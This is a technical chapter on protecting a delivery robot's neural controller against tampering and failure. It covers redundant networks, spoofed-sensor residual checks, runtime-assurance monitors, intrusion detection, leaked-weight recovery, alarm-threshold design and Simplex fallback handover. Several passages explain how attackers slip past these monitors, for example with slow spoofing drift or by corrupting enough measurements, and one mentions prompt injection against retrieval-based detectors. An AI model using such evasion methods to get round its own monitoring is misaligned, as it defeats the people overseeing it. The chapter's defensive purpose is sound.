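### Two copies of one network

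The Apex patent describes running two near-identical networks on separate virtual machines and comparing them. This can detect some tampering that a hash of the weights would miss, such as an altered code library on one of the virtual machines. However, it doubles the computation and may detect tampering late. For example, if altered weights affect a network's output only at crossings, the two copies will agree until the robot reaches a crossing.

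Diverging outputs don't show which copy is wrong. In one version of the design, the controller responds by taking the first network offline and running only the second. If the intruder altered the second, the tampered copy then controls the machine. Checking the hash of each copy would identify the altered one if its weights have changed. Adding a third copy and taking a majority vote would also identify a copy tampered with outside the weights.

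Agreement between the working network and its backup is much weaker evidence of security than disagreement is of a breach. Their virtual machines may run on one computer, and an intruder who controls it can alter both networks. Both also read the same camera, so false lines painted on the road mislead them both. Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries also describes retraining the backup whenever the working network is retrained, so any fault in the new data affects both.

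Giving the two networks different weights helps only a little. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, trained pairs of image classifiers on partly different data. Inputs crafted to fool one network succeeded 97.2% of the time on that network and 86.6% of the time on the other. Networks that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories, so they tend to have similar weak points.

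### False sensor readings

An intruder can also leave the network alone and falsify what it reads. For quantities that follow the laws of motion, engineers can catch this with the physical models used in fault detection. The detector subtracts the model's prediction ŷ from the actual reading y:

r_t = y_t − ŷ_t

Noise pushes this difference, called the residual, up and down, whereas a false signal tends to push it in one direction for a long time. The detector therefore adds up the residuals with a rule such as CUSUM.

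Suppose the delivery robot compares how far it moved each second according to its satellite receiver with how far it moved according to its wheels. In normal driving, the differences between the two, or residuals, average zero with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and are independent of one another. The CUSUM rule with the earlier threshold of 7.94 then gives a false alarm about every five hours. If a false satellite signal shifts the robot's apparent position by 5 centimetres a second, the rule raises an alarm after about 16 seconds, when the position is wrong by 0.8 metres.

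A slower shift is much harder to detect. At 1 centimetre a second, the average delay by the same formula is about 21 minutes, and by then the error is nearly 13 metres, easily enough for the robot to mistake a road for a pavement. The robot therefore needs to check its absolute position occasionally as well, for example against a landmark on its map. A large residual doesn't prove an attack, because a wheel slipping on ice also produces one.

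### When the monitor reads false measurements

The residual check can fail if an intruder controls the wheel sensors as well as the satellite signal, because the prediction and the satellite position can then agree on the same false route. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a preprint on mobile networks, Al-Eryani (2026) works out how many false measurements a runtime-assurance monitor can receive and still correctly detect when to hand over to the fallback controller.

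Suppose four sensors measure the robot's distance from the kerb. Two read 2 metres and two read zero. An attacker controls two of the sensors, but the monitor doesn't know which two. The robot may be safely on the pavement or about to roll into traffic, and no calculation with these four readings can determine which. A fifth sensor would let the monitor determine the distance, because at least three of the five would be uncompromised and would agree.

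In general, a monitor can withstand q false measurements only if removing any 2q measurements would still leave enough to determine the system's state. The measurements can be of different quantities, because a model of how the system moves connects them over time.

If the system fails this test, an attacker can make a safe course and a dangerous one produce identical measurements. A monitor that uses only those measurements can't tell the two apart, so it will sometimes allow an accident if it lets the controller continue, or interrupt a safe machine if it intervenes. Better training or a faster computer can't remove this trade-off between safety and availability.

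Al-Eryani simulated such an attack on a ring of six mobile-network cells, where safety meant keeping every cell's load within 1 unit of its target.

| How the monitor deals with the measurements | Largest departure from target | When the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation that suits the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits one estimate to all of them by least squares | 0.77 | Step 14 |
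| Intervenes when the possible explanations conflict | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Intervenes when any possible explanation nears the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |

The monitor in the last row is the best choice in theory. It can't miss a real danger as long as the true state is among the explanations it considers, and it interrupts the controller only when one of those explanations is close to unsafe. But an attacker can still force the fallback to take over at will. On a delivery robot with a sound fallback, the attacker could strand the robot on the pavement but not steer it into traffic.

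A few measurements that the attacker can't influence can sharply increase the number of false measurements the monitor can withstand. In the simulation, six measurements came from users' phones and the rest from counters inside the base stations. With two trusted counters, the monitor could withstand one false measurement. With three, it could withstand false values in all six phone measurements, because the three counters were enough to determine the state of the network.

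The position of the counters matters as well as their number. In one comparison, two neighbouring counters allowed for two false measurements, while two distant counters allowed for only one. Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this result.

The designer can also require the monitor to determine only which side of the safety limit the system is on, which may take less information than determining the full state. When the limit applied to the total load rather than each cell's load, the monitor could withstand three false measurements instead of one.

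The wheel sensors inside the delivery robot's casing are harder for an attacker to reach than a satellite signal. They are enough to enforce a speed limit, but they can't keep the robot off the road by themselves, because counting wheel turns doesn't show where the robot started.

The proof assumes a simplified, linear model of the network, and its guarantee of safety without needless interruptions holds exactly only if the measurements have no noise. It also assumes that the attacker corrupts the same measurements throughout, knows the model perfectly, and can use the learned controller to push the system in the direction that the monitor can't detect. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the attack became detectable in 92% of trials.

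Errors in the defender's model are more worrying. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 recorded samples, with an error of about 0.14%, and the standard test then gave three as the number of false measurements the monitor could withstand, when the true number was one. A builder should therefore check how clearly the remaining measurements determine the state, given the noise, not just whether they do. These numbers come from small simulated networks and don't apply to robots, but no monitor could resolve the tie between the four kerb sensors.

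### Intruders in the software and the network

An intruder usually has to get into the machine's software before altering weights or sensor data, and intrusion detection looks for signs of this entry. Matching activity against signatures of known attacks is precise but misses new attacks. A learned profile of normal use could catch those too, so machine learning seems well suited to the task.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010 that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has already seen than at picking out something new and hostile. Training a detector only on normal traffic means assuming that the training data cover everything harmless, which they called a closed-world assumption, but real traffic varies far too much for that. Mistakes also do much more harm than in film recommendation, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion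 can be very expensive. An alarm that only flags unusual traffic also leaves the analyst to work out what happened and what to do about it.

They added that researchers had little realistic data to test on, because companies rarely share their traffic, and that attackers adapt to whatever detector they face. They still wanted researchers to use machine learning, but advised aiming each detector at a narrow, well-understood threat and studying why it works when it does.

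Later work supports much of this. *ConCap* (2025) reports that false alarms overwhelm modern security centres, and that practitioners distrust published research results, largely because of poor test data. According to *Is there a Trojan!* (2023), Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that mistakes in the use of machine learning were widespread.

Newer designs still have this problem. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examines five detectors that represent network activity as a graph, and finds nine gaps in how researchers evaluate them. Among other things, evaluations omit how much the threshold varies, how the detector copes with an attacker who tries to evade it, and how long it takes to raise an alert. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt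 Injection* (2026) still lists the closed-world assumption as a structural weakness, along with the thousands of false alarms a day that even a 1% false-positive rate can cause. It favours detectors that look up reference material and reason about it, but these are open to new attacks, including prompt injection and poisoning of the reference material.

This evidence is stronger on false alarms and weak testing than on whether anomaly detection can work. Most of it concerns general computer networks, where thousands of people do unpredictable things. A delivery robot runs a fixed set of programs and might contact only its maker's server, a map service and a dispatcher. Its maker can list the programs and connections it allows and set an alarm for anything else, such as the repeated requests to particular websites in the Apex patent's refrigerator example. This approach follows Sommer and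 Paxson's advice to keep the task narrow, and it may not need machine learning. It won't stop an intruder who uses an approved connection, for example with a technician's stolen password.

Intrusion alarms on office networks usually go to an analyst, who would respond too slowly to protect a moving machine. In *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, a 2024 submission to the US government, Cardenas notes that analysing an attack and restoring a system can take hours or days. A vehicle under attack may hit a pedestrian before a remote operator can step in, so the vehicle has to protect itself until then.

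Cardenas adds that existing methods of automatic recovery depend on safe states chosen in advance, and fail if those states are unsafe when the machine needs them. For instance, the delivery robot's maker might program it to pull over to the building side of the pavement, where a market stall stands on Saturdays.

### A stolen network

Stealing a copy of the robot's network weights changes nothing on the robot. The hash of the weights still matches, the sensor data has not been falsified, and the network drives as well as before. The theft matters because someone with a copy can study it in private and find inputs that cause the network to make mistakes.

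Shan and colleagues designed Neo, a system that replaces a leaked classifier with a version that resists adversarial inputs made using the leaked one. The owner trains the new version from scratch on the original data, plus a secret set of unrelated images for each category. In their simplest example, pictures of stop signs are added to one of the existing categories of a network that sorts everyday objects. Neo itself uses images from an image generator, which can supply a very large number of different sets. The versions behave almost identically on ordinary inputs but differ elsewhere.

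Most attacks on the old version would still work on the new one, as the 86.6% figure shows, so Neo adds a filter. An attacker who tunes an input on the leaked version tends to fit it too closely to that version. Neo takes the label y that the new version gives to an input x, and compares how well each version fits that label:

Δ = loss of the new version on (x, y) − loss of the leaked version on (x, y)

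The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a version assigns to the label. If both versions assign an ordinary image a probability of 95%, Δ is zero. If the leaked version assigns an attacker's image 99.9% and the new version assigns it 70%, the losses are 0.001 and 0.357, so Δ is about 0.36. The owner uses ordinary images to set the threshold, based on how many false alarms are acceptable. If several versions have leaked, Neo computes Δ for each and uses the largest.

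Across four image-recognition tasks, including skin cancer and face recognition, Neo withstood 7 to 10 successive leaks. Attackers who adapted to the defence typically reduced that number by less than one. Earlier methods, which train sets of networks to have different weak points, could not reliably withstand even one leak.

Shan and colleagues count a recovery as successful if no more than 20% of attacks get through. They consider this reasonable because classifiers often misread close to 20% of ordinary images anyway. That rate is far too high for a robot at a crossing, where an attacker could expect to succeed within about five attempts. The filter also has to run every leaked version of the model on every input, so after seven leaks the machine would be running eight networks, the seven leaked ones and the current one.

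Neo was designed for a network on a company's server, where the owner can install a new version and keep it from the attacker for a while. A robot carries its weights on board in public places, so a thief who took one robot apart can get the new version by taking apart another. Neo's filter also needs probabilities for categories, which the robot's steering network doesn't produce.

Recovery begins only after the owner has noticed the leak, and Neo relies on other tools to detect it. Shan and colleagues suggest intrusion warnings, access logs, or evidence of attacks on the network. In principle, the robot's maker could look for evidence of attacks by training a second version of the network before any leak and running both versions on recorded images. If an image fits the version in service suspiciously well but fits the unreleased one much less well, somebody might have a copy of the version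 in service. However, this evidence appears only after the thief has started to use the copy.

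## Setting the alarm threshold

A hash check on the weights has only two outcomes, but an anomaly score or a CUSUM total can take many values, so the robot's maker has to decide how high it may rise before the robot acts. If the scores of normal and abnormal windows overlap, any threshold will produce false alarms, misses or both.

### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off at every possible threshold by plotting the detection rate (the share of events that raise an alarm) against the false-alarm rate (the share of normal windows that do). Both rates are zero when the threshold is so high that nothing crosses it, and 100% when it is so low that everything does. A detector that raised alarms at random would lie on the straight line between these two points, so a useful detector's curve must lie above it.

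Suppose the scores of the delivery robot's normal windows follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of windows in which an event begins follow the same curve shifted up by 4.74. The table gives three points on this detector's ROC curve.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate per window | Events detected | False alarms in 50 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 99% | 300 |
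| 3.09 | 0.1% | 95% | 30 |
| 3.87 | 0.0056% | 81% | 1.7 |

The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.9996 whichever row the maker picks, because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Nearly all of those false-alarm rates would make the robot unusable.

The AUROC can even be a poor guide to which detector is better. Suppose one detector scores 90% of events above every normal window but can't distinguish the other 10% from normal operation. Its AUROC is 0.95. A second detector, whose scores for normal windows and events form two equally wide bell curves centered 2.33 standard deviations apart, has the same AUROC. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the first catches 90% of events and the second catches 22%.

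*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for surveillance video with thresholds set to catch 90% of anomalous frames. Even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second, or nearly three frames in four.

### How many alarms are real

When events are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagines a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one normal record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it raises a false alarm on one normal record in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms are false.

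These figures come from Bayes' rule. Let p be the share of windows that contain an event, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The delivery robot has one event in 30,000 windows, or 50 working days. With 95% detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would average about 30 false alarms and 0.95 true ones over those 50 days, so about 3% of alarms would be real. Perfect detection would barely change that figure. Cutting false alarms to one in 30 working days would raise the share of real alarms to 36% if detection stayed at 95%, or to 33% if detection fell to 81%, as in the last row of the table.

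People stop responding to a detector that is usually wrong. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a detector well before half its alarms were false. To keep false alarms down to half of the total, the robot could raise only one false alarm in about 53 working days. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per window, a fleet of a hundred robots would send its dispatcher about 60 false alarms and two real ones a day. If the dispatcher ignored half of all alarms, the detection rate would in effect drop from 95% to 48%.

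Repeated false alarms can make people less responsive, but an automatic response such as braking works as well on the thirtieth false alarm as on the first. The share of alarms that are real therefore matters most when a person has to respond.

### What each error costs

A false alarm can have several costs:

- Lost service. The robot stands still and the food gets cold. In cars, according to *LSRE* (2025), too many alarms can also destabilise the planning software and lead drivers to disengage the system.
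- An unsafe stop, for example in the middle of a crossing.
- Needless retraining. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) uses a detector to decide when simulated robots should retrain. A false alarm there uses up a round of training and can make the robot's behaviour drift. The detector raised false alarms on 1% of normal windows on flat ground and up to 7% on rough ground.
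- Ignored alarms. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust the detector, which makes later misses more likely.

A missed detection can lead to an injury, a ruined robot, or an attacker's weights controlling the robot until something else reveals them. The harm depends on how long the problem goes undetected. If the detector raises the alarm in the following window, the miss may have delayed recovery by only a minute. If it can't detect that kind of tampering at all, the robot may run on altered weights for months.

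### A threshold based on costs

Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. For a window with score x, raising an alarm has an expected cost of C_F × P(normal | x). Not raising one has an expected cost of C_M × P(event | x). The alarm is the cheaper choice when

C_M × P(event | x) > C_F × P(normal | x)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two probabilities equals p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio L(x), which is how many times more likely the score is in an event than in normal operation. Rearranging gives the rule:

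raise an alarm if L(x) > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − p) / p

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and p is 1/30,000, the cut-off is 29,999/1,000, or about 30. A score at the cut-off raises the probability of an event from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 1,000, which is enough to justify an alarm because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm.

For the detector with the bell curves, L reaches 30 at a score of about 3.09, the middle row of the table. This is therefore the best threshold when a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, even though 97% of its alarms are false. Over 50 working days, its expected loss is equivalent to 80 false alarms, with 30 from actual false alarms and 50 from a 5% chance of a miss. The expected loss is about 310 for the lower threshold and about 190 for the higher one.

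Different costs can make a good detector worthless. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, ran two networks that control robot arms in a simulator and tested whether acting on a monitor's alarms saved anything. An alarm stopped the attempt and reset the arm. For this response, they derived a break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p / (1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm)

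In one setting, 13.7% of attempts failed, so p/(1 − p) was 0.159. The monitor caught 88% of the failures, on average 87 steps before they would have timed out. This saved 0.079 resets per failure, while each false alarm added 1.24 resets because the arm had to start a new attempt. The monitor would therefore have broken even with false alarms in about 1% of successful attempts. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would break even with false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts.

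Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared real monitors in 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The usual measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of the 15 combinations showed a reliable saving over never intervening. In a separate test with weakened networks, which failed more often, one monitor saved money in three of six evaluations.

Every failure in these simulations was a timeout, so a miss wasted time and hurt nobody. A delivery robot's misses are much rarer but far more harmful. If one miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the robot's detector would be worth having even with 900 false alarms in 50 days. Whether the detector is worth having depends heavily on this ratio, which the robot's maker can only estimate.

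### Fixing the false-alarm limit first

In the Neyman–Pearson approach, the maker chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and then looks for the rule that detects the most events without exceeding that rate. The best rule again compares the likelihood ratio with a cut-off, but the false-alarm limit determines the cut-off. The maker doesn't need to know how often events occur or how harmful missed events and false alarms are.

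A limit on false alarms makes sense when a fixed number of people can check them. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) applies this reasoning to a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where engineers can process a limited number of false alarms. One version of its detector caught 23.4% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 52.9% at 5%. On the delivery robot, false alarms on 1% of windows would mean six a day.

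A limit is also easier to justify for security breaches and for events that nobody foresaw. An attacker decides when to strike, so past frequency is a poor estimate of p. For an unforeseen event, the maker doesn't know the distribution of scores either, so nobody can compute L. The cost-based rule is better for familiar faults, such as a failing camera, if service records show how often they occur and what they cost.

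Choosing a limit still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and working out that judgment is a useful test of any limit. For the detector with the bell curves, one false alarm in 30 working days corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1,200. That is the best threshold only if a miss is about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. A maker who thinks a miss could injure a pedestrian would find a factor of 25 hard to defend, unless separate checks on each image and command prevent such injuries.

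### Combining two detectors

Suppose the robot has two detectors, each of which detects 95% of events and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of windows. It can act when both raise an alarm or when either does. If their errors are independent, the chance that both raise a false alarm in the same window is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that both detect an event is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

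The lower half of the table assumes that half of each detector's errors have a cause that affects both detectors. For example, if both use the same camera, low sun can trigger false alarms in both, and still water can mislead both.

| Rule | Events detected | False alarms in 50 working days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 30 | 3% |
| Both agree, independent errors | 90% | 0.03 | 97% |
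| Either one, independent errors | 99.75% | 60 | 1.6% |
| Both agree, half the errors shared | 93% | 15 | 6% |
| Either one, half the errors shared | 97% | 45 | 2% |

With a shared camera, requiring agreement leaves 15 false alarms, 500 times the 0.03 that a maker would predict by multiplying the two error rates as if they were independent. Pairing a camera with a laser is safer. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a network's map of a scene with laser measurements, although this works mainly for tasks that involve shape and distance.

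If the errors are independent, requiring both detectors to agree can improve both error rates. Each detector can use the lower threshold from the first table, which gives 99% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate. Together they detect about 98% of events and raise three false alarms in 50 days. Both results are better than those of a single detector with 95% detection and a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

Requiring two detectors to agree before raising the alarm makes sense only when both can detect the same event. A hash check responds to altered weights and a camera score may respond to floods, so a robot that waited for both would miss nearly every event. Detectors for different events should each be able to raise the alarm alone, and the maker has to divide the total false-alarm limit among them.

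A single detector can also confirm its own alarm over time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every intrusion alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. *LSRE* uses hysteresis, which generally means a warning needs stronger evidence to switch on than to stay on. In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, this filter cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. But a persistent reflection can still cause a false alarm, and waiting for confirmation can delay genuine ones.

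### Lighter and heavier responses

A robot that can respond in several ways should have a separate threshold for each response. Slowing down for a minute is much less disruptive than a round of retraining, so it should require less evidence. The table applies the cost-based rule to three responses, with invented cost ratios and the same p of 1/30,000.

| Response | Cost of failing to respond ÷ cost of a needless response | Likelihood-ratio cut-off | Probability of an event at the cut-off |
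|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down for a minute | 10,000 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stop and call a person | 1,000 | 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Retrain the network | 10 | 3,000 | 1 in 11 |

With the bell curves, the robot would slow down needlessly for about three minutes a day, which customers might not notice. The cut-offs can also vary by location. If a miss is ten times as harmful at a crossing as elsewhere, the cut-off for stopping there falls from 30 to 3, as long as the robot can stop before it enters the road.

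As with CUSUM, the evidence for retraining can build up over many windows. Likelihood ratios from independent windows multiply, so three windows with a ratio of 15 each give 3,375, which passes the cut-off of 3,000. Windows that all come from the same mirrored shop front are not independent, so their ratios can't be multiplied this way.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a milder response to the same alarms. The robot paused, sometimes lowered and released what it was holding, drew back and tried again, instead of resetting the arm. This made the added penalty from acting on alarms 3 to 13 times smaller, but in the two main settings, acting on alarms was not reliably better than doing nothing with any of the monitors.

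A mild response can still do harm. In one test with a weakened network, 51 of 87 failed attempts had passed through a point from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded. With the recovery manoeuvre, the number was 41.

### Calibrating the threshold on normal data

Real scores rarely follow a neat bell curve. Conformal calibration sets a threshold without assuming any particular distribution. The maker records n normal windows, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position

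⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new normal window is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the chance that its score exceeds the threshold is at most α, by the same ranking argument as for conformal martingales. With 999 windows and an α of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest recorded score.

A target of one false alarm in 30 working days requires at least 17,999 normal windows, or about 30 days of recording from one robot. The guarantee is an average over all the recordings the maker might have made, and a threshold based on one extreme score can be too low by chance. Even if the windows are independent, there is a 37% chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds the target and a 5% chance that it is more than three times the target. A fleet of a hundred robots could collect ten times as many windows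 in three days, and the maker could then set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which varies less.

A robot's neighbouring windows aren't exchangeable, so the maker can calibrate on whole days instead, setting the threshold at the highest score seen in 29 normal days. If the days are exchangeable, the next normal day has at most a one-in-30 chance of any false alarm, however closely related its windows are.

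Calibrating the threshold on normal data doesn't limit how often the alarm misses a real event. If the maker had recordings of 19 floods, it could set the threshold at the lowest of their scores, and a twentieth flood of the same kind would have at most a 5% chance of scoring lower. The maker can't do this for an event that nobody foresaw, because it has no recordings of one.

Theory can sometimes supply the distribution of normal scores. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates known points in camera images and a check on how well those points fit together. On normal images, the check's scores closely matched a chi-squared distribution, so a builder could calculate a threshold from it. But a limit of one false alarm in 18,000 depends on the far end of the distribution, where few test images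 fall and a mismatch is hard to notice.

The guarantee no longer holds under drift, because new windows are not exchangeable with the recorded ones. If the maker sets the threshold at 3.87 in summer, and dark winter images then raise the average normal score by one standard deviation, false alarms go from one in 30 working days to more than one a day. If drift lowers the scores instead, false alarms become rarer, but the robot may miss more events.

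Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saw this kind of change in simulation. They set one monitor's threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, but the rate averaged 26.5% on tasks left out of the calibration. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a failure detector for changed conditions and tests it on simulated and real robots, with permissive and conservative thresholds.

Recalibrating the threshold on recent data can help, provided someone confirms that those data are normal. Otherwise, scores from a robot with altered weights could raise its own threshold until the tampering no longer triggered an alarm.

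### Error rates on real machines

Few tests on working machines report both false alarms and missed events. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a camera-based monitor on a two-armed robot that packs reels into a tote. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) examines a network's internal activations and includes attempts that an operator stopped when they went wrong. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses records of everyday driving to predict when a driver will take over from the car.

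| Machine and task | Events detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, packing reels | 15 of 18 failures | None in 40 trials |
| Robot, stove task | 8 of 11 failures | 1 in 8 successful attempts |
| Robot, cups task | 8 of 14 failures | 1 |
| Cars, driver takeovers | 102 of 308 takeovers | 29 of 1,268 normal windows |

The packing robot has the best results, and 13 of its 15 attempted recoveries succeeded. But even with no false alarms in 40 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% per trial. On the cups task, the monitor missed all four failures on the first cup, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any stage the monitor had learned.

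In the driving data, the false alarm rate depended heavily on the unit counted. The threshold in the table was meant to give false alarms in 2% of normal windows and gave them in 2.3%. Another threshold, meant to give false alarms in 5% of the short intervals within each window, gave them in 5.3% of intervals but 10% of windows, because a false alarm in one interval counts as a false alarm for the whole window. At the stricter threshold, only 61 of the 308 takeovers had an alarm at least a second ahead.

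Published rates can be inconsistent or come from a different period than the deployment. *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that inspects a residential site for hazards. It reports a missed-detection rate below 5%, but detection rates of only 88% for standing water and 85% for damaged facilities. These figures seem to conflict unless they measure different things. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering robot that worked on 108 motors in a factory. Its makers added the anomaly monitor after that run and measured the monitor's detection rates in later stress tests, so the factory run doesn't show how often the monitor would have stopped production needlessly.

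## Handing over control and taking it back

An alarm protects a machine only if something else can take over in time. Most designs for the handover follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines the advanced controller, which here is the neural network, with a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe and a decision module that checks each command from the advanced controller. If a command would be dangerous, the module gives control to the fallback. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers and install updates on safety-critical systems, and every application needs its own switching rule.

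### The recoverable region

A fallback can't rescue a machine from every situation. For example, braking can't stop a robot in time if it is 10 centimetres from a wall at full speed. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) specifies that this region contains no unsafe states and that a machine that starts inside it and follows the fallback's commands never leaves it.

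The decision module has to act while the machine is still inside. If s is the current state, a is the network's proposed command and f(s, a) is the state one time step later, the rule is:

hand over if f(s, a) lies outside the recoverable region

The network's command then never reaches the motors. Phan and colleagues list three ways to run this check. The module can simulate one step, compute every state the machine could reach within the step, or use a region shrunk in advance by the furthest the machine can move in one step.

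If the fallback only brakes, the earlier stopping calculation gives the delivery robot's recoverable region. With a person walking towards it, the robot has to start braking by the time they are 1.8 metres apart, so that distance is the edge of the region. If wet paving halves the robot's braking power, the distance grows to about 3.1 metres, and a decision module that still used 1.8 metres would hand over too late.

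This check would not catch the flood, because still water may look like clear ground in the laser data, and every command to drive on would then look recoverable. An anomaly detector has to trigger the handover instead, while the robot still has room to stop. Suppose the water becomes clearly visible in the camera image from 4 metres away. The robot needs 0.7 metres to stop, which leaves 3.3 metres, or about 2.5 seconds, for the alarm. At ten frames a second, a detector that waits for ten high scores in a row takes one second to respond. If it waits for thirty, it takes three seconds, and the robot drives into the water even if the scores are accurate.

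### Retraining the network while the fallback drives

In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control until a person re-enables the advanced controller. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the advanced controller and returns control to it automatically.

After a handover, the network runs in *shadow mode*. It still receives the machine's state and outputs commands, but only the fallback's commands reach the motors. At every step, an adaptation module simulates the effect of the network's command and assigns the command a reward. A command that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region gets a large negative reward, and any other command gets a reward for performance. The module then adjusts the network's weights by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded commands more likely.

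The module could instead train the network to copy the fallback, but the network might then become as slow as the fallback. Phan and colleagues also found that the network's own dangerous commands are valuable training data. They compared two ways of training networks to balance a simulated pole on a cart. One replaced each dangerous command with a safe one and trained on the replacement. The other kept the dangerous command as a training example with a penalty, and used safe commands only to end the run. Networks trained on replacements gave a dangerous command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties gave none. Any machine that corrects its network's commands and then trains on the corrected record may therefore leave the fault in place.

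The test for returning control to the network is stricter than the test for letting it keep control. Phan and colleagues offer two versions. The decision module can simulate the network's next few steps and return control if none of them would cause another handover. Or it can wait until the machine is a set distance inside the boundary, as it does in their simulated rover.

The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, brakes at 1.6 metres per second every second, and has 32 distance sensors around its edge. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. Another 0.01 metres allows for objects that stick out between two sensor beams. At speed v, the decision module hands over if the next step would bring the nearest obstacle closer than

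0.2 + v²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.01 metres

At full speed the braking distance is 0.2 metres, so the limit is 0.41 metres. At half speed it is 0.26.

The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, whatever the rover's speed. The extra 0.40 metres is the distance the rover covers in five steps of a tenth of a second at full speed. Without this margin, a network that regained control at 0.42 metres could lose it again at the next step.

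The rover can't meet this condition by braking alone, because stopping leaves it just as close to the obstacle. In its fallback mode, the rover therefore stops, picks a safe direction at random, turns and drives until it has enough room. The delivery robot parked in front of a mirrored shop window needs a similar fallback.

The rover's rule would also need changing for a pavement. To avoid another handover for one second while a person approaches, the delivery robot would need its 1.8 metres plus the 2.6 metres that the robot and the person together cover in that second, or 4.4 metres. No ordinary pavement has that much clear space on every side, so a rule based on the nearest object in any direction would leave the fallback in charge for the rest of the day. The delivery robot's maker would have to count only objects in or near the robot's path.

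### What the simulations found

Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions among 12 fixed obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 runs and was in control for 70,974 steps in total, each of which produced one update to the network. They then tested saved versions of the network without the fallback, each from the same 1,000 starting positions, and ended a run as soon as the fallback would have taken over.

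| Updates in shadow mode | Runs needing a handover | Runs out of time | Runs reaching the target | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| About 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |

After 20,000 updates, the network needed fewer handovers, but its average return (the total reward in a run) was lower than before retraining, and more of its runs ran out of time. The decision module hands control back as soon as the rover has enough room, even if retraining is unfinished, so a partly retrained network can be driving. The fallback still protects the rover, but the rover may do its job less well for a while.

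Shadow-mode updates reduced handovers far more than extra ordinary training did. After another 71,000 ordinary updates, 108 runs in 1,000 still needed a handover, and after 3 million, 78 did. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary training starting from random positions, while shadow mode collects examples close to the boundary, where the network makes its dangerous mistakes.

The improvement was measurable only in the obstacle field used for training. In other fields the network usually reached the target but sometimes overshot it, and Phan and colleagues give no counts. Even in the training field, 8 runs in 1,000 still needed the fallback, so retraining does not justify removing it.

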